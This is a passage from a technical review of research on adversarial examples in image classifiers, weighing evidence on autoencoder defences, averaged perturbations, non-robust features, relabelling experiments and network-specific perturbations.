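Other studies show that an autoencoder can remove perturbations without a classifier competing for the remainder. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), an autoencoder trained only to remove random Gaussian noise cleaned adversarial images almost as well as one trained on adversarial images. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, worked with "unlearnable" images, which contain small changes added so that a network trained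 on them fails on ordinary pictures. They rebuilt these images with a variational autoencoder and trained a new classifier on the results. It reached higher accuracy on clean test images than classifiers trained on JPEG-compressed copies with the same reconstruction error, so the autoencoder had removed the harmful changes selectively.

The second result may not apply to every adversarial perturbation. In Yu and colleagues' theory, the changes that spoil training most are nearly the same within a class and very different between classes, and a limited code tends to suppress such changes. A perturbation computed separately for each image need not have that structure.

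*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) compares random and adversarial noise within the same bound. Its autoencoder receives an image and the label a classifier gave it, and uses separate weights for each label. If an attack makes the classifier call a cat "dog", the autoencoder rebuilds the image with the weights for dogs and does it badly. Random noise usually leaves the label correct, so the autoencoder rebuilds the image well. The difference between the image and its reconstruction is therefore larger after an attack, which Kalaria and colleagues attribute to the wrong label. We can't tell from this experiment whether an autoencoder without labels would treat the two kinds of noise differently.

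### Which part does an ordinary classifier use?

Yang and colleagues' interpretation holds only if R also contains what an ordinary classifier relies on. They trained one classifier on whole images, one on remainders and one on rebuilt images, and tested each on all three kinds of image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | CIFAR-10: x | CIFAR-10: R(x) | CIFAR-10: G(x) | Restricted ImageNet: x | Restricted ImageNet: R(x) | Restricted ImageNet: G(x) |
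|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, x | 96.0 | 92.7 | 18.9 | 82.5 | 11.2 | 65.3 |
| Remainders, R(x) | 95.8 | 96.2 | 18.1 | 63.3 | 82.1 | 5.4 |
| Rebuilt images, G(x) | 51.8 | 25.7 | 75.3 | 44.5 | 1.7 | 74.1 |

The CIFAR-10 results fit Yang and colleagues' reading well. The ordinary classifier loses little accuracy when it gets only the remainder, R(x), and does badly on the rebuilt image, G(x). On Restricted ImageNet the result is reversed, with 65.3% accuracy on G(x) and 11.2% on R(x). Yang and colleagues mention an exception to the pattern for R, but still conclude that a classifier trained on whole images ignores the class information in G. A classifier that ignored this information could not label nearly two thirds of the rebuilt images correctly with 203 classes to choose from.

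The 11.2% doesn't prove that the ordinary classifier ignores R's contents, because a remainder looks so unlike a photograph that a classifier could fail on it even if the information is there. The classifier trained on remainders still scored 63.3% on whole photographs, so some of what it learned must be present in them. These results suggest that both parts contain a good deal of class information. Even a classifier trained on the "class-redundant" part reached about 75% on either dataset.

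The training objective also allows the autoencoder to add a class signal that was not in the photograph. Because it receives the whole image, the autoencoder could infer the class and subtract a faint class-specific pattern from its reconstruction, with very little increase in reconstruction error. The pattern would then appear in the remainder, where D could learn to detect it, and D's high accuracy on R would depend partly on this added signal. Nobody has shown that this happened. It can't be the main reason for D's accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the ordinary classifier, which never trained on remainders, classifies them almost as well. On Restricted ImageNet, the ordinary classifier scores only 11.2% on remainders, so the added signal could be the main reason there.

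### What happens when the attacker knows about the autoencoder

If perturbations land in R, discarding R could protect a classifier. Yang and colleagues ran each image through the autoencoder and classified only the rebuilt version. They distinguish grey-box attackers, who know the classifier but not the autoencoder, from white-box attackers, who know both. The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, under ℓ∞ attacks. HGD and APE-GAN, two earlier defences that also clean the image before classifying it, were trained on adversarial examples.

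| Defence | Unaltered images | Grey-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HGD | 80.8 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
| APE-GAN | 90.9 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| Autoencoder trained on unaltered images | 86.8 | 77.1 | not reported |
| Autoencoder with adversarial training | 81.2 | not reported | 40.5 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.8 | 51.7 | 49.0 |

In the grey-box test, the undefended classifier got every attacked image wrong, and using the rebuilt images raised accuracy to 77%. On Restricted ImageNet, the same defence raised accuracy from 0% to 52.5%. So these perturbations had left plenty of usable class information in G. The grey-box comparison with adversarial training is uneven, though. Adversarial training adds no separate filter, so an attacker who knows the classifier knows the whole defence.

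Separating class information may not explain much of the defence's success. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues set γ to 0.002, a thousandth of the value they used for the cross-tests above. With so little weight on D's accuracy, G should be close to an ordinary autoencoder. A filter that removes small changes of any kind could presumably provide much of the same protection.

Some attacks also remained effective after the autoencoder rebuilt the image. A grey-box attacker using StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of adding noise, reduced accuracy to 19.4% on CIFAR-10 and 4.8% on Restricted ImageNet without targeting G. This is easy to explain if the autoencoder copies the bent outlines along with other coarse features, but harder to reconcile with the idea that attacks on an ordinary classifier fall mainly on R.

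A white-box attacker runs the usual untargeted search on the autoencoder and D_G, the classifier trained on rebuilt images, as if they were one network. Yang and colleagues point out that the perturbation then mainly distorts G instead of R. HGD and APE-GAN fell to zero against such an attacker. Yang and colleagues give no white-box score for their autoencoder without adversarial training, which would have tested the split directly. With adversarial training, the autoencoder scored 40.5%, below the 49.0% of ordinary adversarial training against the same kind of attack. Against kinds of attack not used in training, it averaged 51.4%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

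The adversarial training also taught the system to put the perturbation in R. For images that the attack had badly distorted, the extra objective rewarded D_G for finding the right class in G(x′) and D for finding the most probable *wrong* class in R(x′). A perturbation that ends up in R after this training is there because of the objective.

Earlier defences had run into the same problem. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested the best ImageNet defences of the time against perturbations containing only low frequencies. The defended networks were roughly as vulnerable as undefended ones, which suggests that their apparent robustness had depended on attackers using high frequencies. Similarly, joining the 2014 autoencoder to the classifier produced a network that was easier to attack than the classifier alone. Adding a filter changes which information the system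 uses, and an attacker can then target that information instead.

Yang, Guo and colleagues reached the opposite answer in *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*. They split a network's internal features, rather than an image's pixels, into class-relevant and class-irrelevant parts, and assumed that a perturbation changes the class-irrelevant part. They trained the first part to identify the class whether or not the image had been attacked, and the second to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. A perturbation leaves traces in the second part because that part is trained to detect them. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they define "class-relevant" differently. The other study uses it for information that is useful to a standard classifier, while Yang, Guo and colleagues use it for information that is useful even under attack. A perturbation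 can easily change the first kind of information while largely missing the second.

### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

Another approach is to look for class information in the perturbation, or in the classifier's response to it, without training an autoencoder. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) uses the fact that many networks average their features over all positions in the image before the final linear step. Classifying each position first and averaging afterwards gives the same scores, so the network can also provide a separate prediction for every patch. In an attack targeting "sombrero", more and more patches switched to that class over 20 steps, until they outweighed the patches that still supported the right answer. This shows where the predictions changed, but not what the noise in those patches contains.

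Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that perturbations contain parts of objects that people could recognise if there were less noise around them. The noise should differ from one network to another, and each network should pick up only some of the object's features. Averaging perturbations from many networks should therefore cancel the noise and assemble the features. For each image x, they computed

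V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ),

where Vᵢ is the perturbation computed for network i and Nᵢⱼ is a little random noise that makes each copy of the image slightly different. With m = 270 networks and n = 10 copies, every averaged perturbation combined 2,700 separate ones. They did this for 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and kept four other networks aside for testing.

With untargeted attacks, the averages showed the object in the photograph as a negative, with light and dark reversed. Menn and colleagues call this masking. Adding the negative to the image lowers the contrast of the features that support the correct class. With targeted attacks, they also saw the perturbation add features of the target class, which they call generation. When the target was "tiger", a Siamese cat got oranger fur and stronger stripes, and when it was "cock", a hen got a larger, redder crest.

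To measure how recognisable the masking was, Menn and colleagues flipped the sign of each untargeted perturbation, adjusted its mean and contrast to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and asked people to choose among the 20 classes. They showed each of four sets of 50 perturbations to twelve people. After the best and worst scores in each set were dropped, people averaged 80.7% on perturbations made with the basic iterative method, a form of projected gradient descent. Guessing would give 5%. VGG-16, one of the held-out networks, classified 56.0% of the same perturbations correctly, and 38.0% of those from each of two other attacks. On perturbations from a single network, it scored between 4.5% and 5.5%, which is no better than guessing. Menn and colleagues didn't show the single-network perturbations to people, so they have no direct measure of how much averaging helps people recognise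 the class.

The correct answer in this test was the class of the *original* photograph. The 80.7% result is good evidence that the averaged noise contains information about the object, and that people can use this information once someone has inverted and enlarged the noise. It supports the weaker reading of claim A, in which noise spoils evidence for the right class. It isn't evidence that untargeted noise looks like the class the network predicts.

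### What averaging could introduce

Menn and colleagues repeated the averaging without added random noise, and the shapes still appeared, though less clearly. Two attacks that search by trial and error instead of following gradients produced similar shapes on smaller sets of images. They also avoided clipping the attacked images to the permitted colour range, after noticing that clipping alone can leave a copy of the photograph in the perturbation. For instance, clipping allows a fully bright pixel only to darken, and the sign flip then displays that darkening as bright.

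A harder problem is that averaging increases the relative size of whatever the perturbations have in common. Suppose each perturbation consists of a pattern common to all networks plus a part that is independent in each. Averaging N of them keeps the common pattern at full strength and shrinks the independent part by a factor of √N, which is 52 for 2,700 independent perturbations, or about 16 if the ten copies for each network are nearly identical. A common pattern only 2% to 6% as long as the independent part would therefore be as strong as the noise in the final average. The pattern might be real but a very minor component of any one perturbation.

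Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each change in a perturbation and set its size to 0.02, so that all perturbations had the same size. The four test networks averaged 81.8% accuracy on the clean photographs and 82.0% with random signs. The averaged perturbations cut this to 13.2%, so the common pattern is clearly effective on its own. A perturbation computed only for ResNet-50 reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, but left the other three test networks at an average of 63.3%. Most of what makes an attack work on its own network evidently doesn't carry over to others. The recognisable shapes therefore explain transfer better than they explain why a network fails on perturbations computed for it.

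Menn and colleagues also cut their averaged perturbations along the object's outline. Keeping only the part inside it lowered the test networks' accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Keeping only the background lowered accuracy to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background covered more of the image. They took this as a sign that recognisable features cause most of the drop in accuracy.

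Averaging may have biased this comparison too. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* (2023) looked for image regions that matter only to particular networks, so that attackers could leave them out and improve transfer. The regions it kept were mostly the object and its surroundings. It suggests that training labels lead every network to rely on the object, while different networks rely on different parts of the background. If so, averaging perturbations across networks would reinforce changes to the object and cancel changes to the background, regardless of how much each change had affected its own network. "Inside the outline" is also a loose definition of a recognisable feature, since it includes any fine-grained noise on a dog's fur.

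The same selection makes generation harder to study. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) explain that all networks can mask the same car, since its shape and tyres are already in the photograph, but there are many ways to turn a car into a plane. For their targeted examples in 2023, Menn and colleagues chose pairs of similar classes, because the networks' features tended to cancel out when the classes were very different, such as a car and a snake. They give no recognition rates for targeted perturbations of photographs, so their only support from photographs for the stronger reading of claim A, that the noise supplies evidence for another class, is a few favourable examples.

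Averaging matters less for handwritten digits. On MNIST, a test network matched 46% of the single-network perturbations from one attack to the original digit, compared with 10% for guessing, and averaging did not raise this rate. The averaged perturbations also contained new digit-like shapes, such as a clear 7 in the perturbation of a 1, although the attack did not target any particular class.

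## Are perturbations made of predictive patterns that people do not use?

Averaging hundreds of perturbations gave only a few favourable examples for the stronger reading of claim A, that the noise supplies evidence for another class. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested this reading by training new networks on perturbed images, each labelled with the class the attack had aimed for, and checking whether those networks could classify ordinary photographs. If the noise contains real evidence for the wrong class, a network should be able to learn from it.

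### How a pattern can be useful but not robust

By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a useful feature f is also robust if it still predicts the label y, which is +1 or −1, after the worst allowed perturbation. Its usefulness is E[y·f(x)], where E is the average over the data, and its robust usefulness is

E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)].

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a simple formula for a feature that is a weighted sum of colour values, f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x. With an ℓ∞ bound,

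robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖₁/s.

With an ℓ2 bound, the Euclidean length ‖a‖₂ replaces ‖a‖₁.

Suppose two classes of 32×32 images differ in brightness and in a faint fixed pattern. Measured from the overall mean, the average brightness is +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class. In one class, the pattern raises half of the 3,072 colour values by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Each colour value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is 20 times the size of the pattern's shifts. The table compares classifiers that each use only one of these features, with ε = 8/255.

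| | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.89 | 0.61 | 97.7% | 91.5% |
| Faint pattern | 0.94 | −2.01 | 99.7% | about 0% |

The faint pattern predicts the class of ordinary images better than brightness does because its thousands of tiny differences add up. But the attacker may change each colour value by 0.031, three times the strength of the pattern, and so can reverse it completely. Standard training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so it does not push a classifier to rely on brightness instead.

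Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. His candidates were the main directions in which the pictures vary. The fine-grained directions were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. He could build a feature that was both by adding up many weak ones, as in the example.

He could also build one by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture fits the definition of a non-robust feature, although its only predictive part is robust. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this gap in the definition but argued that such mixtures could not have produced their experimental results.

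### Rebuilding images to keep only robust features

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They trained a network adversarially and used its last layer of internal features, g(x), as a stand-in for the robust features of an image x. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed it over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until its internal features nearly matched g(x). They gave the resulting image x's label. Any other pattern in it came from the randomly chosen image, so it was unrelated to the label.

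They then trained an ordinary, undefended network on these rebuilt images and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ℓ2 bounds.

| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
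| Standard, images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control rules out the rebuilding procedure as the cause. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, did not lower this accuracy much, and networks of a different design showed the same pattern. So whether ordinary training makes a network fragile depends partly on the data.

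Adversarial training still works much better, and its advantage grows with the size of the perturbation. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ bounds in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network scored 42.2% at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%.

They think non-robust features had come back. They compared the network with four others trained the same way from different random starting weights. At 8/255, about 90% of the perturbations that fooled the first network also noticeably shifted the average output of the other four, which suggests that all five had learned the same fragile patterns from the rebuilt images. Crawford and colleagues argue that a robust feature can contain useful non-robust ones, so a dataset cannot force a network to use the whole robust feature. If they are right, the rebuilding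 experiment shows that data affect robustness but doesn't cleanly separate robust features from non-robust ones.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The other experiment bears more directly on claim A. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class t, and computed a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as t. They then changed the image's label to t. For example, a picture of a cat with a faint perturbation towards "deer" was labelled "deer" in the new training set. They trained a new network on only these pairs and tested it on unperturbed images with their true labels.

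The experiment used two methods to choose the targets. With random relabelling, every image gets a random target, so shapes and other robust features have almost no connection with the new labels. With fixed relabelling, each class always moves to the next one on the list, so every cat is labelled a deer and every deer a dog. Robust features then predict the new labels but give the wrong answer on the test set, where a network that learned from shapes would call an ordinary deer a dog.

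| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because Ilyas and colleagues sorted its 203 classes into nine groups, and the dog group contains 118 of them. If the test images are spread evenly over the original classes, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score 58%.

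The networks learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs, so the perturbations can't all exploit patterns that matched the first network's training labels by chance. Engstrom and colleagues explain that an attacker could exploit a chance pattern as easily as a predictive one, but a second network trained on the attacked images would then learn the same useless pattern and do no better than guessing on the test set. They don't claim that every perturbation carries class information, and some demonstrably do not.

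Fixed relabelling also addresses the mixed features that Goh constructed. An attack on such a mixture reverses only its fragile, useless part and leaves the predictive part unchanged. The predictive part is then paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned the mixture would fail on the test set.

### Could shapes have leaked into the noise?

A targeted perturbation may very slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. With random relabelling, a network could learn from these traces, which would be the only link between robust features and the new labels. To measure this leakage, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only ten linear features that provably survive small perturbations. After training on randomly relabelled images, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so leakage could account for a substantial part of the 63.3%. This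 is a lower bound, since a deep network might find more. With fixed relabelling, the classifier scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so Goh found no sign that leakage had helped there.

In a related control, Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the relabelled sets using an adversarially trained network, which perturbations of the same size usually cannot fool. New networks trained on these sets scored 25.2% with random relabelling and 5.8% with fixed relabelling. They also scored the fixed version against the shifted labels, in which the right answer for a deer is "dog". The two rows below differ only in the network used to make the perturbations.

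| Perturbations computed on | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With the first kind of perturbation, the new network mostly ignored the visible objects, even though they predicted its training labels well. It did learn from them with the second kind, as a person would. Fixed relabelling is the better evidence despite its lower accuracy, because a network had to rely on the faint patterns rather than the misleading shapes to classify anything correctly.

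The finding has held up well. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers, Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the effect when they rebuilt the relabelling experiments. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% in 2026. The original networks also scored 55% after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, so they had not simply learned quirks of the old one. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for any data distribution, the perturbations contain enough class-specific features for a wide two-layer network, a much simpler model, to learn from.

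The same account could also explain transfer. If several networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed relabelling from a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. The account predicts this relationship, though five designs is a small sample.

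None of this measures how much of a perturbation's effect comes from predictive patterns. A perturbation could contain enough class information to train a new network, but much of its effect could still come from peculiarities of the network it was computed for.

### Two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case in which a classifier learns the data perfectly and is still fragile. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x comes from a Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier answers

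sign(x·Σ⁻¹μ).

If the coordinates vary independently, this gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance, so coordinates that vary little get large weights.

Suppose there are two coordinates, with μ = (1, 0.1) and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.02, which gives weights of 4 and 250. A typical point of the positive class has a score of 4·1 + 250·0.1 = 29, and the classifier makes fewer than one error in ten million. But a step of length 0.12, almost entirely along the second coordinate, can bring that score to zero. The classifier is fragile because the attacker measures a step by its ordinary length, while the step's effect on the classifier depends on its size relative to how much the data vary in that direction. The fragility does not come from overfitting or from missing information about the data.

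Their first theorem puts a number on this mismatch. It considers an attacker who pays a penalty C for longer perturbations instead of facing a fixed limit, and gives the extra loss from the attack as

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where d is the number of dimensions and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A direction with variance v contributes (Cv/(Cv − 1))² − 1. That is 0.23 when Cv is 10 and 120 when Cv is 1.1, so directions with little variation account for nearly all the damage. For a fixed total variance, the loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction and the two ways of measuring distance agree.

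The second theorem, for a slightly relaxed version of the problem with a fixed limit, describes adversarial training. The classifier still learns the true mean, but it replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. Adversarial training thus treats every direction as noisier than it is, and the quiet directions are affected most. With 1/λ = 0.01 in the example, the weights become about 3.7 and 8.2. Fooling the classifier on a typical point now takes a step of 0.50 instead of 0.12, but the error rate on unaltered points rises to about 0.75%. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds a human preference about which differences should count, and that the data alone would not supply it.

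The model shows that accurate learning can produce fragility, but not that photographs behave the same way. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that in a simple two-class Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data so far that nearly all of it is mislabelled. Nothing like this holds for CIFAR-10, so a reader who saw only the Gaussian case might find learning from mislabelled images much less surprising than it is.

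### Invisible, or visible and meaningless?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but their experiments involved no human observers. The perturbations they used for relabelling were also small. On a CIFAR-10 image, their ℓ2 bound of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 steps out of 255 in each colour value if the change is spread evenly. On a 224×224 photograph, their bound of 3 allows about 2.0 steps. If people cannot detect such a faint change, the experiments show only that networks use information that people cannot get at normal contrast. Claim C requires that people would not use that information even if they could see it.

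Enlarging the pattern would help distinguish these possibilities. Menn and colleagues' observers could usually name the original object from enlarged perturbations, so at least some of the information is meaningful to people once they can see it. But those perturbations were averaged over many networks, so the result doesn't show whether people could read the patterns from which a new network learned to recognise deer.

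*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests an intermediate answer. It hypothesises that non-robust features respond to small patterns that mean nothing on their own but usually occur with larger patterns that people can interpret. A perturbation can then change the small pattern without changing the larger one. On this view, a network would be using part of something people recognise, rather than a statistical quirk unrelated to the object. This would also explain why Crawford and colleagues found non-robust features in images rebuilt to contain only robust ones.

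People also don't use some robust features. Engstrom and colleagues mention a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so calls a horse on grass a frog. Background colour easily survives a small perturbation, but nobody identifies a horse by it. In the worked example, too, brightness is robust and predictive, but a person wouldn't call it a property of the object. Robust features therefore cannot be the same as the features people use, even if the two are often similar.

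In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner treats the question as partly philosophical. If a network detects something "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans", its accuracy on a test set doesn't settle whether it has found a real property of the object or an artefact.

### Non-robust features in medical images

The question matters in medicine because a pattern that doctors cannot interpret might still be a real sign of disease. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random relabelling on five sets of medical images, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and ultrasound. They shrank the images to 32×32 pixels, used an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

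Networks trained only on the relabelled images did better than guessing on all five datasets. They scored 59.2% on the tissue samples (guessing gives 11%) and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia (guessing gives 50%). Mouton and colleagues did not use fixed relabelling, so leaked robust features may have contributed to these scores.

They also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. The table covers the tissue samples and a set of retinal scans. The corrupted images had ordinary damage such as blur, noise, altered contrast or JPEG compression.

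| | Tissue, unaltered | Tissue, corrupted | Retina, unaltered | Retina, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Standard training did better than adversarial training on all five sets when the test images were of the same kind as the training images, but worse on four of the five when the test images were corrupted. This fits the idea that some features predict the class but depend on fine detail that a different scanner or file format could destroy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those features, because adversarial training also changes other things about a network. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap.

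No radiologist or pathologist took part in the experiments, so the assumption that a specialist would find the relabelled images unchanged but mislabelled is untested. The images' small size also makes this assumption harder to assess. A pathologist does not normally diagnose tissue from a picture 32 pixels wide, so some of what looks uninterpretable at that size might be familiar to one at full resolution.

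### When a fragile pattern points the wrong way

In all these experiments, non-robust features help a classifier unless an attack or some other damage alters the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that these features can also mislead a standard classifier on unaltered photographs. They ran two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training (ℓ2, ε = 1), on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

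| | Adversarially trained network right | Adversarially trained network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the 2,140 photographs that only the adversarially trained network named correctly. They call these "jammed" because they think a non-robust pattern outweighed good evidence for the right class. When they removed fine detail with a low-pass filter, the standard network named 31.8% of them correctly. A stronger filter reduced the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only it had named correctly.

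These changes are less dramatic than they look. By construction, the standard network starts at 0% on the jammed photographs and 100% on the others, so any disturbance can only raise the first figure and lower the second. Many of the photographs are probably close to a decision boundary, where small changes of any kind alter the answer. When 2% was cropped from the edges, 738 of the 2,140 jammed photographs were no longer jammed, but 873 new ones were. Which photographs are jammed also depends heavily on the network, and the sets for different network designs had little overlap.

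Zhang and colleagues tested whether the misleading detail would work in other photographs by combining the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the coarse content of another. The standard network gave the jammed photograph's wrong answer for only 0.17% of the combinations, hardly more than the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of its own photograph. By contrast, a network could learn the patterns in the relabelling experiments from one set of images and use them on another.

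The basic idea of a misleading non-robust feature is still consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account. Usefulness is an average over images, so a feature that predicts the class on most images will indicate the wrong class on some. In the example with two made-up classes, the faint pattern indicates the wrong class on about 0.3% of unaltered images.

It is less clear whether such features explain the 2,140 errors, because two standard networks also make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often a second standard ResNet-50, trained from different starting weights, correctly classifies a photograph that the first gets wrong. If this also happened on about 4% of the photographs, the number of jammed images would reflect ordinary disagreement between networks and would not be evidence that non-robust features interfere.

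## Can a perturbation work without carrying class information?

The relabelling experiment showed that a new network can learn from the perturbations that standard attacks produce. An attack might still succeed without a pattern that another network can learn. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations for nearly every CIFAR-10 image that fool one network but that another network learns nothing from.

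### Perturbations that fool only one network

To the usual targeted loss L(f, x, t), where f is the attacked network and t the wrong class, Nakkiran added the average loss for the correct label y on ten more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights:

L(f, x, t) + (1/10) Σᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y).

The second term rises whenever a perturbation makes the other ten networks less confident in the correct class. A pattern that predicts class t in ordinary photographs should affect those networks too, so the search has to avoid such patterns and find one specific to f.

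Nakkiran tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network not used in the search, then repeated the fixed relabelling with these images. The table gives percentages for bounds of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 2.5 (ℓ2). The last two columns show how a network trained on the relabelled images scored on ordinary test images.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
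|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new attack fooled f almost as often as the standard one, but it rarely made another network predict the same wrong class. The network trained on the new attack's relabelled images learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels, which is why it did so well on the shifted labels.

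But the second term also rewards changes that raise the ten networks' confidence in the right class, so the perturbation could contain faint evidence for the original object. Under fixed relabelling, that evidence would be correlated with the shifted label and would lower accuracy on the true labels further. Random relabelling avoids this problem because the new label is then unrelated to the original class. When Crawford and colleagues ran that version in 2026, their network scored 11.3%, about what guessing gives, compared with 62.0% for standard perturbations. So Nakkiran's perturbations carry practically no usable evidence for the wrong class, though they may carry some for the right one.

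Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns to exploit. The images are all black or all white, coded as −1 and +1, with random noise of up to 0.1 in every colour value, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule gets these images right even if an attacker changes each value by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

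The same network was still robust after one pass through the training data. Nakkiran's explanation is that fitting the wrong labels requires a function that changes very steeply. Tanay and Griffin had drawn a similar link between overfitting and tilted boundaries in 2016. The network becomes fragile only when the training data has both pixel noise and wrong labels. This shows that overfitting can make a network fragile even when the data contains no fragile features that predict the class, but networks trained on photographs may behave differently.

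Engstrom and colleagues, including Ilyas, accepted all this but replied that fixing a network's quirks would not be enough to make it robust. They also pointed out that the perturbations that did not transfer between networks were the same ones that a new network could not learn from, as their account of transfer predicts.

### How often do standard attacks find such quirks?

Nakkiran had to look for these perturbations deliberately. Crawford and colleagues, who call them adversarial bugs, tried to count how often a standard attack produces them. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design and computed

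score = JS(f̄(x), f̄(x + δ)) / ρ,

where f̄ is the average output of the four and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The divisor ρ is the average distance between unaltered images of the original class and the target class. A score of 1 means that the four networks respond as if someone had replaced the picture with one of the target class. A score near 0 means that they barely respond at all, and the perturbation counts as a bug.

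The next table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a score below 0.10.

| Bound | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

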